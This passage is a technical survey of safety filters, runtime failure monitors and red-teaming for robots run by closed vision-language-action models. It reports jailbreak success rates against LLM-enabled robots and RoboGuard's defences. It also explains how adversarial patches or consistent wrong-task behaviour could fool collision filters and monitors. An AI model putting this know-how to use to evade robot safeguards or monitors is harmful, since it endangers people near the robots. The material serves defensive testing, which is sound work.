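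Google DeepMind designed its robot models to stop when a person enters their working area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### Errors in perception and in the robot model

Hu and colleagues prove that their filter prevents every collision between the gripper and the obstacle, yet the robot still collided in more than a fifth of attempts. The proof assumes that the software picks the right obstacle, measures it accurately and encloses it completely. In practice, the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, the detector misplaced the obstacle, or the clean-up step removed some of the obstacle's points. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm could still hit something, as they could with Park and colleagues' filter.

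Even a small error in measuring the distance to a person changes the arm's final distance from them by the same amount. If the camera places a person 5 cm farther away than they are, the arm in the example above will settle 5 cm from them instead of 10, and the filter will report no problem.

Römer and colleagues reduce this risk by accounting for every position a person could be in. They expand the person's measured position into a region that covers the largest possible measurement error, the sensor delay and the distance the person can move in the time available. They do the same for the robot, allowing for its error in following a planned path. If the two regions don't overlap, no combination of errors within the bounds can cause a collision. The robot has to slow down earlier, and the method still can't protect someone the sensors miss completely.

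An attacker could try to cause such a miss with a patch that hides an obstacle from the filter's detector, because patches can mislead object detectors as well as VLAs. The patch would defeat the filter even if it didn't affect the VLA. A deployer can make this harder by giving the filter a depth sensor or laser scanner and having it treat anything solid as an obstacle, without having to recognise it.

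The filter also needs $f$ and $g$, which describe how the robot moves. These are well known for a factory arm but much harder to write down for a walking robot. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a filter by trial and error. This filter learns to estimate how much margin the robot will have left after a candidate action if the worst permitted disturbance occurs. With it, a real four-legged robot jumped across a 25 cm gap and landed safely. In simulation, a filter that had learned only to avoid failure left the robot with its hind legs on the starting side.

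The proof holds only if the learned estimates are exact, and a neural network's estimates never are. This approach therefore replaces the risk of a wrong model of the robot with the risk of a wrong estimate, which may be harder to check.

### Corrections that confuse the VLA

A correction can put the arm somewhere that no demonstration covered, and the VLA may be unable to continue from there. Hu and colleagues saw this when their filter lifted the arm higher than usual to clear an obstacle.

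Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a real Franka arm that had to put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer. An obstacle always blocked the direct path. They fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, another open VLA, on 200 demonstrations per task and used the VLSA filter. Without the filter, the robot collided in every attempt and completed 30% to 70% of them. With it, the robot never collided, but π0.5 completed only 5% of attempts.

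They then replaced 150 of the demonstrations with more varied ones. One set contained curved and offset paths with no obstacle in the way, and another showed the arm going over or around an obstacle. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision.

| Demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
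| Direct paths, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. The gain over direct paths with π0.5 is far too large to be due to chance. The same filter raised π0.5's success in SafeLIBERO, which seems to contradict these results. This may be because the 200 near-identical demonstrations left π0.5 unable to recover from even a small detour.

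This is one of the more practical uses of hosted fine-tuning, because it needs only ordinary demonstrations recorded along different paths. The skill also carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task with 100 obstacle-avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of attempts.

π0.5 still needed the filter after training on the varied demonstrations. Without it, the model avoided collisions in 80% of attempts at the sponge task after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

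### Braking along the planned path

Römer and colleagues keep the arm out of unfamiliar positions without retraining. Their filter, PACS, slows or stops the arm but never steers it off its planned path.

1. Join the actions in a chunk into one smooth path that respects the arm's limits on speed and acceleration.
2. Plan the next short stretch of motion, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
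3. Check that this whole motion stays safe wherever the person could move in the meantime.
4. If it does, carry out the short stretch. If not, carry out the stop from the last motion that passed.
5. Repeat this up to 1,000 times per second.

The robot therefore always has a stop that the filter has already checked, whatever the VLA proposes next. If the robot starts safely and each new motion ends in a checked stop, it remains safe indefinitely, as long as sensor errors and human speed stay within the stated limits.

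A real robot arm sorting blocks while a person reached into the same area succeeded in 80% of 30 attempts with PACS and 43% with a control barrier function. Across four combinations of task and policy, the average success rate was 80% with PACS and 79% with no filter. The robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time without a filter and never with PACS.

When a robot must touch people, PACS can limit the energy of a collision instead of forbidding contact. Römer and colleagues allowed 0.265 J for hitting a free hand, 0.014 J for a clamped hand and 0.001 J for a fork near a face. If the moving part has an effective mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.42, 0.10 and 0.03 m/s, using $E = \tfrac12 mv^2$. In tests of the feeding task, the robot put the fork into the mouth of a printed face in 63% of attempts, both with and without PACS.

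Braking works well with people because they usually move away, but a robot that brakes for a bottle will wait in front of it forever. A control barrier function could steer around the bottle. A deployer could combine the two by braking for people and steering around fixed objects, though this brings back the risk of confusing the VLA.

PACS also depends on the VLA not detecting that the robot has slowed down. Römer and colleagues gave their policies only images and joint angles, not speeds. A deployer can't inspect what a closed model infers from its inputs, but can test whether the robot still succeeds at half speed.

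### Checking plans for harms that distance can't measure

A collision filter would let a robot put bleach in a drinking glass or pick up the wrong bottle, as long as it didn't hit anything on the way. Cui and colleagues found that VLAs often grasp a similar-looking object neatly and without collision. Only a check on the meaning of the task can catch such errors, and this check is easier with an embodied-reasoning model because it writes down its plan.

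Asking the planner to judge its own instructions is unreliable. Cui and colleagues tested two open embodied models, RoboBrain2.0 and RynnBrain-CoP, on harmful instructions. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of the openly harmful ones but only 20% of those where the danger depended on subtle details of the scene. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% and 36%, respectively.

RoboGuard, which did little against jailbreaks in Yeke and colleagues' tests, did much better in the original experiments. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, designed it so that the language model writing the safety formulas never receives the user's words, which leaves a jailbreak nothing to act on. This model receives only the safety rules, the list of functions the robot can perform and a map of the objects and places around it. One of its formulas might be

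$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto(region 2)},$$

which means that the robot must never go to region 2, perhaps because a person is standing there. If the planner's function calls break any of the formulas, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies them.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. They worded each task in ten ways and tried it in three simulated environments, with a planner based on GPT-4o. For the last two rows of the table, the attacker developed the jailbreak against the robot with RoboGuard already running.

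| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, built on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with RoboGuard's formulas and map | – | 5.2% |

The robot completed every harmless task with and without RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful prompts. In one test, the prompt was to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the map was empty, then wrote a new formula and blocked the approach when a person appeared.

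Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas, for example when the language model had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. When the model did not reason step by step before writing the formulas, RoboPAIR's success rate in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

These results probably differ from those of Yeke and colleagues because the kinds of harm differ. A forbidden place appears in a function call such as "goto", but the force of a movement may not. A deployer can reduce this problem by giving the planner specific functions, such as "place gently", and leaving out any that allow force.

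RoboGuard could approve the instruction that a planner such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 sends to a VLA, but it can't check the motion that follows, so the robot also needs a collision filter.

### Fallback controllers and lost connections

Every filter needs something to do when it finds no safe action. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, and PACS carries out its last checked stop. More generally, a deployer can pair the VLA with a much simpler controller that engineers can verify, and let the VLA drive only while the simple controller could still take over safely. Let $B$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe, and let $F(x,a)$ be all the states the robot might reach by taking action $a$ in state $x$. The software accepts the VLA's action only if

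$$F(x,a) \subseteq B,$$

and otherwise hands control to the simple controller. The VLA itself can be as unreliable as it likes. This is an old idea in control engineering, and an alarm from a failure monitor can trigger the same switch.

A lost connection is a simpler problem, because the software on the robot can detect it with a clock. Suppose a chunk lasts one second and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop. If no new chunk has arrived after 0.7 seconds, the arm must start braking so that it stops on the path the software has already checked. With a round trip of 0.2 seconds, the robot has to request the next chunk within the first 0.5 seconds. A longer chunk gives more protection against a slow network, but its later actions rely on an older image.

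A late reply can be more dangerous than no reply, because the scene may have changed since the robot took the picture. The software should timestamp every image and discard any chunk based on an image that is too old. After an outage, the robot should take a new picture and request a new chunk instead of finishing the old one. The provider can also return invalid chunks, so the software should reject any with missing values or impossible joint positions.

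Stopping is not always safe either. An arm holding a heavy part should keep its grip and position when the connection fails, but an arm that has pinned someone's hand should let go. A legged robot in mid-jump can't stop until its fallback controller has landed it. The deployer has to work out these cases for each job, and some of them require the software to detect what the robot is holding or touching.

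The fallback also has to work without the network. A collision filter that sends images to a hosted vision-language model, or a RoboGuard that relies on a hosted GPT-4o, would fail together with the VLA. The parts that keep people safe from moment to moment should therefore run on the robot or on a computer wired to it. If a plan checker becomes unreachable, the robot should accept no new plans.

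None of these filter studies reports a test with a lost connection, but a deployer can run one without access to the model. The deployer can cut the network at random moments during trial runs, including while the robot is lifting something, and measure how far the robot moves before it stops.

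## Studies of failure monitors that run alongside the robot

A safety filter can keep a robot's arm away from people even as the robot fails at its task, for example by dropping a bowl. To catch such failures, a deployer needs a runtime monitor, which watches the robot at work and raises an alarm when failure is likely. The robot can then stop, try again or call a person.

Researchers have built failure monitors that use the actions the model returns, the camera images, or the model's hidden states. A deployer with only query access can run the first two kinds but not the third, so the disadvantage of black-box access depends on how much better the hidden-state monitors are.

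### Comparing successive plans

A robot often calls its model again before finishing the current action chunk, so two successive chunks contain plans for some of the same moments. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents STAC, a monitor that treats disagreement between those plans as a warning sign. If the model plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, the robot is probably in trouble.

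1. Sample a batch of chunks for the current image, each $h$ actions long.
2. Let the robot carry out the first $k$ actions of one chunk.
3. Take a new image and sample a second batch.
4. Measure how far the two batches differ over the $h-k$ moments that both cover.
5. Add the result to a running total, and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

One of STAC's distance measures is the MMD statistic described above for detecting model updates, applied here to the two batches of plans for the shared moments. If $D_i$ is the distance at call $i$, the running total is

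$$\eta = \sum_i D_i.$$

Agia and colleagues used chunks of 16 actions, of which the robot carried out 4 or 8, and batches of 32 to 256 chunks.

STAC was tested on small models, each trained for a single task. In a simulated task where two arms had to close a box, the robot often failed erratically, for example by colliding with the lids. STAC caught 99% of these failures and raised a false alarm in 6% of successful runs. In another task, the robot had to cover an object with a cloth and usually failed by letting go too early, in one smooth motion. STAC caught only 12% of those failures.

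STAC's main drawback with a hosted model is the amount of sampling it needs. A one-minute task with one chunk per second takes 1,920 calls at 32 samples per chunk, compared with 60 without STAC. The method also needs overlapping plans, so it doesn't work if the robot carries out every chunk to the end, or if the model returns single actions, as OpenVLA does.

*SAFE* (2025) is mainly about hidden-state monitoring, but it also tests a version of STAC that compares each action chunk with the next and needs no extra calls to the model. On new tasks, this version had an average AUROC of 0.74 across three combinations of VLA and simulator, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary STAC averaged 0.65, and the better of the two hidden-state monitors averaged 0.80. On π0-FAST, ordinary STAC scored 0.85, slightly more than either hidden-state monitor, but on π0 it scored 0.48.

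The single-chunk version is therefore worth trying first. A deployer can compute it from logged traffic and check whether it separates past failures from past successes. But it may produce more false alarms, as Agia and colleagues found when they compared individual samples instead of distributions.

### Judging progress from video

To catch smooth failures, Agia and colleagues run a vision-language model alongside STAC. They give it the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. They prompt it to write questions about the scene, answer them, and finish with "ok" or "failure". The combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model flags a failure.

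The table gives the share of failed runs that each monitor caught, then the share of successful runs in which it raised a false alarm. The real-robot figures come from Agia (2026), *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*.

| Task | STAC | Video monitor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, simulated | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Covering an object, simulated | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
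| Pushing a chair under a table, real robot | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The chair test had only ten successful and ten failed runs. In simulation, the two parts worked well together because the video monitor caught most of the failures in which the robot moved smoothly but did the wrong thing, while STAC caught erratic motion sooner. When the robot failed to close unfamiliar boxes, STAC raised an alarm after about 15 seconds on average, and the video monitor after 21.

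The video monitor's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of model. In the cloth task, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 95% of successful runs as failures, so Agia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three different prompts and took a majority vote. In the box task, the monitor also needed video, because all three models they tried flagged at least 93% of successful runs when given only a single image. GPT-4o took 14 seconds to reply on average, and the researchers queried the video monitor only twice per run. These models date from 2024, and current ones are probably faster and more accurate.

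### Setting the alarm threshold

STAC sets its threshold by conformal calibration, as CertVLA does. With $M$ recorded successful runs and a false-alarm limit of $\delta$, the threshold is the value at position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ when the runs' final totals are sorted from lowest to highest. The limit covers the whole run because the total never falls, so a run that passes the threshold at any moment is still above it at the end.

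Suppose a deployer records 20 successful runs and accepts a 10% false-alarm rate. The threshold is then the 19th-lowest total, because $\lceil 21 \times 0.9\rceil = 19$. If the three highest totals are 6.1, 7.4 and 9.0, the threshold is 7.4. The 20 totals divide the number line into 21 intervals, and the total from a new successful run is equally likely to fall in any of them. Two intervals lie above 7.4, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or about 9.5%.

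Small sets of recordings can't support strict limits on false alarms. A 1% limit requires at least 99 runs. With only 20, the threshold would have to be the 21st score, which doesn't exist. Ten runs can't support a limit below 1/11, or about 9%. Agia used the 95th percentile of ten runs in the real chair test, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover that test.

The 9.5% is also an average over all the sets of 20 runs the deployer might have recorded. For about one set in ten, the true false-alarm rate would be above 18%.

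Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. If the robot fails in 5% of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 80% of those failures, it raises 40 real alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, it also raises about 90 false alarms in the 950 successful runs, so fewer than a third of its alarms are real.

Conformal calibration on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. Agia notes that limiting missed failures would require failed runs too. The false-alarm limit applies to each monitor separately, so two monitors with limits of 5% each can reach a combined false-alarm rate of 10%.

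The guarantee no longer holds when new runs differ from the recorded ones, though some monitors are less affected than others. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box, monitors that measured how unusual the scene looked raised a false alarm in every successful run, while STAC did so in only 7% of them.

As with CertVLA, a new model version requires recalibration, because it may vary its plans more or less than the old one. An attacker can also create scenes unlike any the deployer recorded.

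### Predicting the result of an action

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to recognise failures and to predict them before the robot moves. The monitor uses camera images and the VLA's proposed action chunk. It needs no hidden states, probabilities or repeated samples, so query access is enough.

1. A public image model, DINOv2, converts the camera images into features, and a small network compresses these into a vector $z_t$.
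2. A detector converts $z_t$ into a risk score for the current moment.
3. A second network takes $z_t$ and the next $H$ proposed actions, and predicts the vector $\hat z_{t+H}$ that the camera images would give afterwards.
4. The same detector converts $\hat z_{t+H}$ into a risk score for the future.
5. The monitor raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

The training data must include failed runs, but nobody has to mark when each failure began. The target risk at step $t$ is $t/(T-1)$ for a failed run of $T$ steps and zero for a successful run. In simulation, Liu and colleagues trained on 300 LIBERO runs, used another 50 to choose settings, and used 50 successful runs to set the thresholds. For three tasks on a real two-armed robot, they used 40, 42 and 200 training runs, plus 42 to 100 more for settings and thresholds.

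The studies report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that the monitor catches and the share of successful runs in which it raises no false alarm. The SAFE monitor in the table uses hidden states.

| VLA and tasks | ReAP | SAFE | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, long LIBERO tasks | 0.77 | 0.69 | – |
| π0, long LIBERO tasks | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| π0.5, eight simulated two-arm tasks | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
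| π0.5, folding cloth, real robot | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| π0.5, stacking plates, real robot | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, picking cubes, real robot | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

A monitor that did not use hidden states performed about as well as SAFE or better in every setting. The real-robot figures come from 40 runs per task, so small differences in them mean little.

To measure warning time, Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model estimate when each LIBERO failure began. ReAP's alarms came before the estimated start by an average of 8.1% of the run for OpenVLA (about 43 control steps in a 535-step run) and 4.5% for π0 (about 24 steps). SAFE's alarms came slightly after the estimated start. These averages exclude missed failures, which were 14 of 75 for OpenVLA and 13 of 60 for π0.

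The early warnings came with some false alarms. With the false-alarm rate limited to 15% for each of its two scores, ReAP raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs (28%), close to the 30% that the two limits allow together. With π0, it raised them in only 3 of 90 successful runs.

Because ReAP doesn't use the VLA's internals, a deployer can keep running it after the provider changes the model. Liu and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA runs and used it unchanged on π0, where its balanced accuracy was 0.82 instead of 0.87. When they trained it on π0 and used it on OpenVLA, its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.68. A routine update would probably change the robot's behaviour less than switching to a different VLA, though nobody seems to have tested this.

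ReAP does less well on new tasks. On three LIBERO tasks absent from its training, it scored 0.68 with OpenVLA, hardly more than SAFE's 0.65. ReAP adds little delay, taking 9.7 milliseconds to score an image and about 14 to score a proposed action.

### Monitors that use hidden states

*SAFE* starts from the observation that a VLA's hidden states look similar when it fails, even in different tasks. Its simpler version passes the final-layer hidden state $e_\tau$ at each step through a small network $g$ and adds up the results:

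$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises this score for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. The alarm threshold varies over the run, and conformal calibration sets it from successful runs.

The same experiments show that a deployer loses little ability to predict failures when a provider withholds log-probabilities. The probabilities of OpenVLA's action tokens predicted failure on new tasks with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. For π0-FAST, the best measure based on token probabilities reached 0.69.

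SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, although the robot may have worked normally for most of it. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this by comparing only the highest scores. For a failed run with scores $s^f_t$ and a successful one with scores $s^s_t$, they minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; m - \max_t s^f_t + \max_t s^s_t\big),$$

so the worst moment of the failed run has to score higher than the worst moment of the successful run by a margin $m$. A second term keeps the score high after its sharpest rise. Hide-and-Seek needs hidden states and failed runs, as SAFE does. On new LIBERO tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for SAFE's simpler version, and 0.62 and 0.49 for STAC.

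Park and colleagues also compared Hide-and-Seek with a video monitor based on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. Hide-and-Seek scored 0.84 and took a millisecond per check, while the video monitor scored 0.71 and took 2.3 seconds. But they counted a run as failed if the video monitor output "failure" even once, which makes false alarms likely. A stricter rule, such as requiring two "failure" outputs in a row, might have narrowed the gap.

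### What closed access costs

The most direct comparison comes from Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, who ran monitors of every kind on the same π0.5 runs. Their own monitor uses hidden states to estimate how much of the task remains. At step $t$ of a successful run of length $T$, the remaining share is $1 - t/T$. They fit a linear function of the hidden state to predict it, using successful runs only. The alarm score is

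$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\Big),$$

where $\hat\zeta_t$ is the predicted remaining share and $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. A high score means that the robot is behind schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the monitor with several others. FIPER combines the uncertainty of sampled actions with a measure of how novel the observation is. The action part needs only query access. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the novelty part as based on the model's internals, but group it with the image-based monitors in their tests. A deployer with only query access would have to compute it with a separate image encoder. FAIL-Detect also measures novelty, in either image features or hidden states. Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to judge task progress from robot videos.

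Except in the last column, the table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones in simulation. The last column gives the AUROC for telling failed moments from normal ones on a real Franka arm, as an unweighted average over six tasks.

| Monitor | Signal | Failed runs from this robot needed | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, known tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
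| STAC | Sampled actions | No | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| FIPER, action part | Sampled actions | No | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| FIPER, novelty part | Images | No | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| FAIL-Detect | Images | No | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Robometer | Video | No | 0.78 | – | 0.66 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Video | Yes | 0.92 | – | 0.70 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Hidden states | Yes | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
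| FAIL-Detect | Hidden states | No | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Progress probe | Hidden states | No | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

For the real arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues report averages of 0.78 for the probe and 0.75 for fine-tuned Robometer. Both are higher than the plain averages of the task results, perhaps because the researchers pooled the runs. The probe ranks above Robometer either way, but FAIL-Detect with hidden states has the highest plain average.

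The probe thus beat the original Robometer and roughly matched the fine-tuned version. A deployer with a closed model can run Robometer, because it needs only video. However, fine-tuning it used 300 failed runs in addition to the 300 successful ones, and each check takes 550 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds once the VLA has computed its hidden states.

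To measure the value of the hidden states, Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the public model from which π0.5 descends. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the probe on π0.5 in that test. A deployer could run PaliGemma on their own computer, feed it the robot's images, and train this probe from successful runs alone. Losing access to the VLA's hidden states would then lower AUROC by about 0.05, at least in simulation and with a VLA that descends from PaliGemma.

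The loss from not having access to hidden states looks larger for new tasks on real hardware. There the probe scored 0.81, while the best monitor without hidden states, FIPER's novelty part, scored 0.61. Bhardwaj and colleagues left Robometer out of this test, so the gap may overstate the loss. The real-arm results are also noisy, with only 20 runs per task. For pouring coffee beans, for example, the probe scored 0.26 when its training included that task and 0.84 when it didn't.

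STAC performed much worse in these experiments than in the original study. This may be because π0.5 fails more smoothly than the small models that Agia and colleagues used, but none of the experiments tests this explanation.

Even good monitors often warn late. With false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, the probe caught 19% of simulated failures by the middle of the run and 64% by the end. Fine-tuned Robometer caught 34% and 72%, and SAFE's simpler version caught 8% and 77%. Monitors this slow can rescue a task that is going wrong, but they can't replace a collision filter.

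### Deliberate attacks

None of these studies appears to test a monitor against a deliberate attack. The failures they test come from unfamiliar objects, changed positions and the models' ordinary mistakes. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison of backdoor detectors, in which a monitor of the robot's own state did well only on familiar simulated tasks.

An attack that makes a robot act wrongly but consistently should defeat STAC. This is an inference, but STAC did miss most failures in the cloth task because the motion was smooth. The misspelt instructions that sent π0.5 to the wrong object would probably defeat it too. If the robot carries the bowl steadily to the plate instead of the stove, successive action chunks will be consistent with each other. A progress probe might also miss the error, because the robot is making normal progress on the wrong task. A video monitor given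 the intended instruction has a better chance of catching it, though perhaps only once the bowl is close to the plate.

A monitor that uses the same images as the VLA has the same weakness as the action verifiers described earlier, since one patch could mislead both the monitor and the VLA. ReAP's image encoder, DINOv2, is public, which would help the attacker. If the monitor had its own camera at a different angle, the patch would have to work from both viewpoints. An attacker who only wants to stop the robot has an easier task, because a patch that sets off the alarm is enough.

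A deployer can try some of these attacks without moving the robot, by pasting patches into recorded images and running the monitor on them. For STAC, this means sending the altered images to the VLA and comparing the action chunks it returns. But recorded images don't change in response to the robot's mistakes, so a monitor that passes this test still needs trials on the real robot.

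## Red-teaming and failure-rate estimates before deployment

Before putting a robot to work, a deployer can test the closed model together with its input checks, filters and monitors. Red-teaming searches for conditions in which the robot fails. Finding one shows that the robot can fail that way, but not how often it will do so at work. Random trials estimate the failure rate using tasks and scenes sampled to match those in the workplace. These trials rarely include attacks or very unlucky arrangements of objects, so a good result is weak evidence that the robot would handle either.

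Suppose a search finds an arrangement of cups in which the robot knocks one over 80% of the time. If that arrangement comes up in one task in 10,000, it adds 0.008 percentage points to the failure rate, but if the night shift always leaves the cups that way, the robot will knock one over most mornings.

### Rewording the instruction

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, looked for ordinary ways of wording a task that make a robot fail. Their method, embodied red teaming (ERT), searches for instructions $c_1,\dots,c_N$ that minimise

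$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi,c_i) - \mathrm{Div}(c_1,\dots,c_N),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the robot model $\pi$ completes the task and 0 if it fails, and $\mathrm{Div}$ measures how varied the instructions are. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, carries out the search.

1. Give GPT-4o a picture of the scene and a short label for the task, such as turning off a light. Ask for instructions that users might plausibly give but that would challenge the robot.
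2. Do this five times and keep the most varied set.
3. Run the robot on each instruction and record the failures.
4. Add the failed instructions to GPT-4o's prompt as examples, and repeat.

ERT needs only query access and a way to judge whether the robot succeeded. Karnik and colleagues tested it in three simulators, including CALVIN and RLBench. 3D-Diffuser is a small robot model trained on the tasks in those two.

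| Model and test | Success, original instructions | Success, ERT instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Diffuser, CALVIN | about 90% | 53% |
| 3D-Diffuser, RLBench | 79% | 3% |
| OpenVLA, picking up a drink can | 76% | 30.8% |

For the last two rows, GPT-4o received no feedback from the robot, so step 4 wasn't necessary. Asking GPT-4o to rephrase the original CALVIN instructions reduced 3D-Diffuser's success rate to 66.9%. The instructions it failed on often contained several steps, rare synonyms or adverbs. The model never opened the drawer when told to grip the handle gently and pull. OpenVLA's failures followed no clear pattern, so a deployer couldn't give staff a simple rule for wording instructions.

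Some of the failures come from flawed test instructions. For the task of pushing something into a drawer, one of the low-scoring instructions that Karnik and colleagues list only tells the robot to open the drawer. A person should read the failed instructions before anyone counts them. OpenVLA's 76% success rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 19 successes with one instruction and 25 starting positions. That result is compatible with a true rate from 55% to 91%, though the drop to 30.8% is still too large to be chance.

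Time is the main constraint when testing on a real robot. In CALVIN, Karnik and colleagues generated 10 instructions for each of 27 tasks and then refined them three times, for a total of 1,080 instructions. Trying each one once would take 18 hours at a minute per attempt. A deployer could shorten this by developing the list on an open model, since instructions refined against 3D-Diffuser also made GR-1, another robot model, succeed less often. SABER, the instruction attacker trained on π0.5, could supply smaller edits for the same list. A robot that accepts only approved sentences needs far less of this testing.

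Karnik and colleagues also found that 3D-Diffuser sometimes knocked objects off the table after neutral instructions, such as one to turn a block slightly and keep it in place. They give examples but don't report how often this happened.

### Rearranging the scene

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the instruction unchanged and adds one hazardous or fragile object to a LIBERO scene. It then searches for a position for the object in which the robot does harm with it.

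1. Record the gripper's position, speed and opening during ordinary runs. Mark the areas it passes through, the places where it grasps, and the places where it moves back and forth.
2. Choose a kind of harm, such as a collision, and put a suitable object in one of the marked areas. Check on another VLA that the harm can happen there, and that the task is still possible.
3. Run the VLA being tested. If it does no harm, find the point $x^*$ where the gripper came closest to the object. If the harm is grasping the wrong thing, use the point where the gripper closed nearest to the object.
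4. Move the object from its position $p_k$ towards that point:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^*-p_k}{\lVert x^*-p_k\rVert}.$$

5. Repeat up to ten times, until the harm occurs.

The step $\alpha$ is 1 centimetre, and the software halves it when a full step would put the object inside another one. The search needs only the gripper's path, which any deployer can record, and works without gradients or hidden states. The table gives the averages over ten groups of risky scenes.

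| Model | Harm triggered | Task success in the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 48.4% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 45.3% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 54.6% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 62.1% |

The search triggered immediate harms, such as a collision, more than 95% of the time on average. For harms that require one event to follow another, the rate was 66.1%. In most of the unsafe runs, the robot completed its task or at least handled one of the right objects, so the harm didn't come from a model that had stopped working.

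The more capable models did more harm. In ordinary LIBERO scenes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of attempts and OpenVLA in 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following instructions better may also make unsafe behaviour more likely. A simpler explanation is that a robot has to reach an object to knock it over, and weaker models often don't reach it.

The percentages measure how well the search works and are not failure rates. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the scenes they had optimised for π0.5, a single attempt caused the harm 59.3% of the time, and at least one of five attempts did so 87.7% of the time. The 95.5% is probably higher because the search succeeds if any of its attempts causes the harm. The first placement, before any optimisation, already caused it in 57.0% of single attempts, so for π0.5, putting the object in the gripper's path seems to matter much more than fine-tuning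 its position.

Scenes that cause harm on one model also cause harm on others. Optimising a scene on one VLA raised the rate of harm across the six models by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with the first placement. A deployer could therefore search for scenes on an open VLA and run only the optimised ones on the closed VLA. The same test set could include adversarial patches built on the models from which the closed VLA was likely derived.

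Zhang and colleagues trained a guard on the unsafe runs, which reduced harm on π0 from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. The guard uses π0's internal features, so it won't work for someone deploying a closed model. That deployer could use the same runs to train a monitor such as ReAP, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Searching in a simulator

RedVLA changes only the position of an object. A more general search can vary anything the simulator controls, such as lighting, camera angle, friction or the moment when a person walks in. The cross-entropy method is a common way to run such a search with only black-box access to the model.

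1. Draw 100 scenes at random from a broad distribution.
2. Run the VLA in each and record how close it came to failing, for example the smallest distance between the arm and a person.
3. Fit a new distribution to the ten worst scenes.
4. Draw the next 100 scenes from it, and repeat.

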